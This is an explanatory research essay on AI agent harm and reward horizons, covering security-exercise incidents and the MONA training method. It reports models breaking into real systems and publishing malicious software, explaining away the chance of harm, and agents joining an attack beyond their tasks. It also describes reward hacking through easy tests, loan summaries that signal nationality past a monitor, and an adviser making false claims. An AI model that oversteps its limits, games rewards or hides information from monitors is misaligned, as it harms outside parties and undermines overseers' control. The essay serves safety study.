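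Even if the fall is real, it is at most weak evidence against the instrumental convergence argument. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown does not increase a model's reward when that reward depends only on solving the current math problem. Training that rewards results over a longer period could have a different effect.

### Reckless and strategic harm

An agent causes harm recklessly when it ignores or explains away signs that its action will do harm. It causes harm strategically when it recognizes that an action is harmful or forbidden and takes it anyway because the action serves its goal. Better foresight should reduce reckless harm, but it could make strategic harm worse by helping the agent find more ways to reach its goal.

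In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

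Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the systems were real.

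The researchers then returned to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and edited what it saw. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. With or without that evidence, the model took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time. But when the researchers stated outright in the edited text that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

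Whether the target was real therefore mattered to Mythos 5, but it accepted a substantial chance of harming someone. When questioned, it also lowered its estimate of that chance more often than it changed its plan. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was proceeding. Across many such exchanges in which the model had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent.

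Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it kept interacting with the company's systems after the researchers edited the record.

| What the researchers added | Continued (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67 |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23 |
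| A firm instruction that access was prohibited | 0 |

Evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, presumably because the model already had that information. A warning about permission did change it, although most of the remaining activity after the warning was only reading. A guardrail that predicted real-world effects without addressing authorization might therefore have failed to stop the model.

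Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of continuations that began right after a reminder of the exercise's limits, but in only 40 percent of those that began after it had taken three more turns.

Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or hiding what they did. By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that joined a coordinated attack on another company even though they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

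The office shortcuts fall between these cases. Agents that had read the rules and then took another team's money probably knew they were breaking the rules, which makes their behavior more strategic than reckless. But they may have decided to take it only after the approved route failed. Knowing that an action breaks a rule and planning to break it require different amounts of foresight, so an evaluator should record them separately.

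Several of these agents had no permitted way to succeed. One of Anthropic's research models attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. When the researchers replayed that moment and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command did not work. As with the Gemini models, giving agents an accepted way to report failure may prevent some harm without improving their foresight.

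Training can also teach agents to accept failure. Anthropic left some impossible tasks that reward a model for stopping out of Mythos 5's training, and now considers this a mistake. A copy trained with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits scored an average of 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training can also make rule-breaking more likely. In a simplified simulation of the attack that METR investigated, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in settings that encouraged cheating did so in 38 percent of runs. These findings and the OLMo-3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can make such behavior more or less common, depending on what it rewards.

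An evaluator could use the same editing method to tell reckless agents from strategic ones. The agent would continue from just before the harmful action with one of three statements added: that the action will harm real people, that an unrelated file is out of date, or that the agent may stop and report failure without penalty. A reckless agent should stop when told of the harm, while a strategic agent should carry on. Both should carry on when told about the file. A strategic agent might stop when told it can report failure without penalty, if it was breaking the rule only to avoid failing. A strategic agent could also look reckless if it stopped because it took the statement about harm as a sign that someone was watching, so the evaluator should also run a version that mentions monitoring but not harm.

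## Training with short and long reward horizons

Agents trained on longer tasks can earn rewards for actions that help them several actions later, whereas the OLMo-3 model earned each reward for a single answer. How much the agents gain from such actions depends on the reward horizon, which is how long after an action a reward can come and still count toward it in training.

### How later rewards can teach an exploit

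Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the credit for the action at that step is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. This has the same form as exponential discounting, but here γ is a training setting that developers choose, not a preference inferred from choices.

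Suppose an agent summarizes the staff survey in two steps. It first writes a checklist of what a good summary should cover, and an overseer (a person or program that judges the agent's work) rates the checklist from 0 to 1. The agent then writes the summary, and a program rewards the agent for the share of the checklist that the summary covers.

| Checklist | Reward for the checklist | Reward for the summary | Total |
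|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If γ is 1, training credits the easy checklist with 1.7 and the demanding one with 1.4, so the agent learns to write easy checklists. The same happens whenever γ is above 0.25, because 0.7 + γ then exceeds 0.8 + 0.6γ. Neither step looks alarming on its own, because every item on the easy checklist is reasonable and the summary covers them all.

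Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Developers usually change the reward once they notice the bad behavior, which does not help if nobody notices it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does not depend on noticing. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Under MONA, the credit for an action is

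rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is its immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's judgment of how much it will help later on. Rewards from later steps do not count.

In the example, writing a checklist now earns only the overseer's rating, so the demanding checklist earns more (0.8 versus 0.7). The agent still earns a reward for covering the checklist, but that reward no longer affects how it learns to write one. The agent does not need to know why a demanding checklist is better. The foresight comes from the overseer, which rated that checklist higher because it expected a better summary to follow.

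MONA can remove the incentive for an exploit even if the overseer does not recognize it. If the overseer rated both checklists 0.8, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer the easy one, while ordinary training would credit the easy one with 1.8 and the demanding one with 1.4. But MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. If the overseer rated the easy checklist 0.9 because it looked neater, MONA would train the agent to write easy checklists.

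MONA can also miss good plans. Suppose an unusual checklist would lead to an excellent summary worth 1.0, but the overseer does not see the point of the checklist and rates it 0.5. Ordinary training would give this checklist 1.5, more than the demanding one, but MONA would give it only 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move baffled top players until the game was over, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's judgments are ideal, but real overseers make mistakes.

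### Three comparisons with ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Two of the tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that has long since been replaced.

In the coding task, which resembled the checklist example, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward for each test the program passed. Another LLM rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had prompted the model to write bad code so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

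In the **loan task**, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. In the artificial data, a rule based on income and expenses gave the rewarded answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality gave it every time. Each decision earned 1 or −1, so the highest average score without using nationality was

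0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the model with ordinary training scored higher. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never found any, but when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

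The penalty probably did not cause the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

In the **grid task**, a small program pushed boxes around a 4-by-4 board. Its designers wanted it to push one box into a hole, but it could collect the reward twice by interfering with a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from data that Google DeepMind released.

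| Training | Behaved as intended (%) | Exploited the reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 91.5 |
| MONA | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a strategy that performed the task exactly as intended, so these figures show how well MONA works with nearly perfect oversight. When they applied MONA to an agent that always exploited the reward, the agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA therefore changes which behavior training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

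### Varying the reward horizon

On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps of reward counted toward each action, from one to the task's limit of 50. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did not exploit the reward, and exploitation became more likely as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without exploiting the reward.

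A developer would have trouble finding those horizons because they depend on how many steps the exploit takes. When the researchers changed the grid so that interfering with the camera took more steps, longer horizons became safe. Developers usually will not know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes.

The effect of the horizon is not always so regular. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon earns a total of 91 and an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but does not guarantee that none will occur. An agent with a short horizon can begin an exploit by accident if the first step happens to earn a high reward by itself, and a model may exploit rewards because of tendencies it acquired in other training. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early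 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

### What the overseer should see

In general, the more an overseer's approval depends on how actions turn out, the more MONA resembles ordinary training. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make a decision from each summary and based approval on the result. The exploit returned because summaries that conveyed nationality led to decisions that scored better. An accurate simulator could help an agent avoid harm, but using it to calculate approval could remove much of MONA's protection.

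An overseer who does not see outcomes has a different weakness, because the agent can earn approval by making a bad action look good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, with a larger LLM playing the customer. They scored each purchase from −1, for a product that did not meet the customer's needs, to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0. When the customer rated the advice immediately, its satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero. The adviser had learned to make false claims about products. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, both satisfaction and the purchase score rose.

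These results are compatible. A single false claim was enough to fool the customer, and seeing the outcome exposed the claim. In the loan task, the exploit improved the outcome that determined approval, so seeing the outcome made things worse. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for systems far more capable than people, it will be safer to withhold outcomes and find other ways to catch misleading answers, but neither study could test this.

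Overseers may also be hard to build. Heath replaced the ideal approval on the grid with the predictions of two simple programs trained on examples to recognize intended behavior and exploitation. In the best run, the agent never exploited the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to exploit anything, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

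Heath also confirmed the original grid result, but used the released data instead of repeating the full training. Independent evidence for MONA is therefore still limited. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA as a remedy for deception by agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tests a different remedy and leaves multi-turn exploits to future work.

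### How people reward each step

Research on teaching suggests that people's feedback suits a learner with a short reward horizon. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants gave feedback on single steps, from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

For 36 of the 39, the feedback on a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden added up to a positive total. If a dog earned 0.5 for each of four good steps and lost 0.5 for each of two bad ones, it would gain 1 point per lap. A dog that cared enough about future rewards could keep walking in circles and never enter the house. A learner that considers only the feedback on its current step would have no incentive to follow the loop.

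*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 180 people trained simulated dogs that learned from their feedback. The teachers succeeded with dogs that interpreted feedback as a comment on the latest action. Dogs that maximized their total reward learned to stay on the path but generally did not learn to go into the house. The successful dogs inferred what the teacher wanted instead of maximizing immediate reward, so they were not using MONA. But the teachers' feedback was much like MONA's approval, because they praised a step toward the house for where it led, and so their feedback already included some foresight.

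### Reward horizon and prediction horizon

A system's prediction horizon is how far ahead it can work out what will happen. Shortening its reward horizon does not necessarily shorten its prediction horizon. A model trained with MONA might foresee that an easy checklist would raise the score of its summary, without ever having been rewarded for acting on that prediction. Similarly, LLMs learn much of what they know by predicting one token at a time, yet they prepare rhymes several words in advance.

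A long reward horizon does not guarantee much foresight either. Developers commonly reward an LLM once, at the end of its response, so every part of the response gets credit for the result. Yet the LLMs that played four-in-a-row apparently made little use of the moves further ahead that they wrote out.

The reward horizon may affect what a model tries to achieve. *Fitness-Seekers*, a theoretical essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, compares a model that seeks credit for its current action with one that seeks a high reward for the whole job. The first might be less dangerous, because seizing power with a single action would be nearly impossible. The essay suggests using MONA to train such a model. But if training gives only one reward, at the end of the job, both models would behave the same way during training. The risk from the second model would also depend on how long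 it believed the job to be.

A short reward horizon can make a model's prediction horizon look shorter than it is, so poor long-range forecasts do not prove that a model cannot predict distant events. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* considers a model that can predict such events but optimizes only for results that someone checks soon after it answers. Asked about an event months away, it might write whatever would impress an immediate grader. The proposed remedy is to ask the model in January what it will forecast in February, reward it for how closely its answer matches the February forecast, and continue in this way until the event itself determines the last reward.

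An evaluator could measure the two horizons separately by training two copies of a model on the checklist task, one with ordinary reinforcement learning and one with MONA. In a separate session, each copy would predict which of two checklists would lead to the higher total reward. The table shows invented results, with two possible outcomes for the MONA copy.

| Copy | Correct predictions (%) | Easy checklists written (%) |
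|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 90 |
| MONA, can foresee the exploit | 95 | 5 |
| MONA, cannot foresee the exploit | 50 | 5 |

The MONA copy writes equally few easy checklists whether or not it can foresee the exploit, so its foresight cannot be inferred from its choices alone. If a user later told it to get the highest total score it could, a copy that foresees the exploit could start writing easy checklists immediately, while one that does not would first have to discover that they raise the total.
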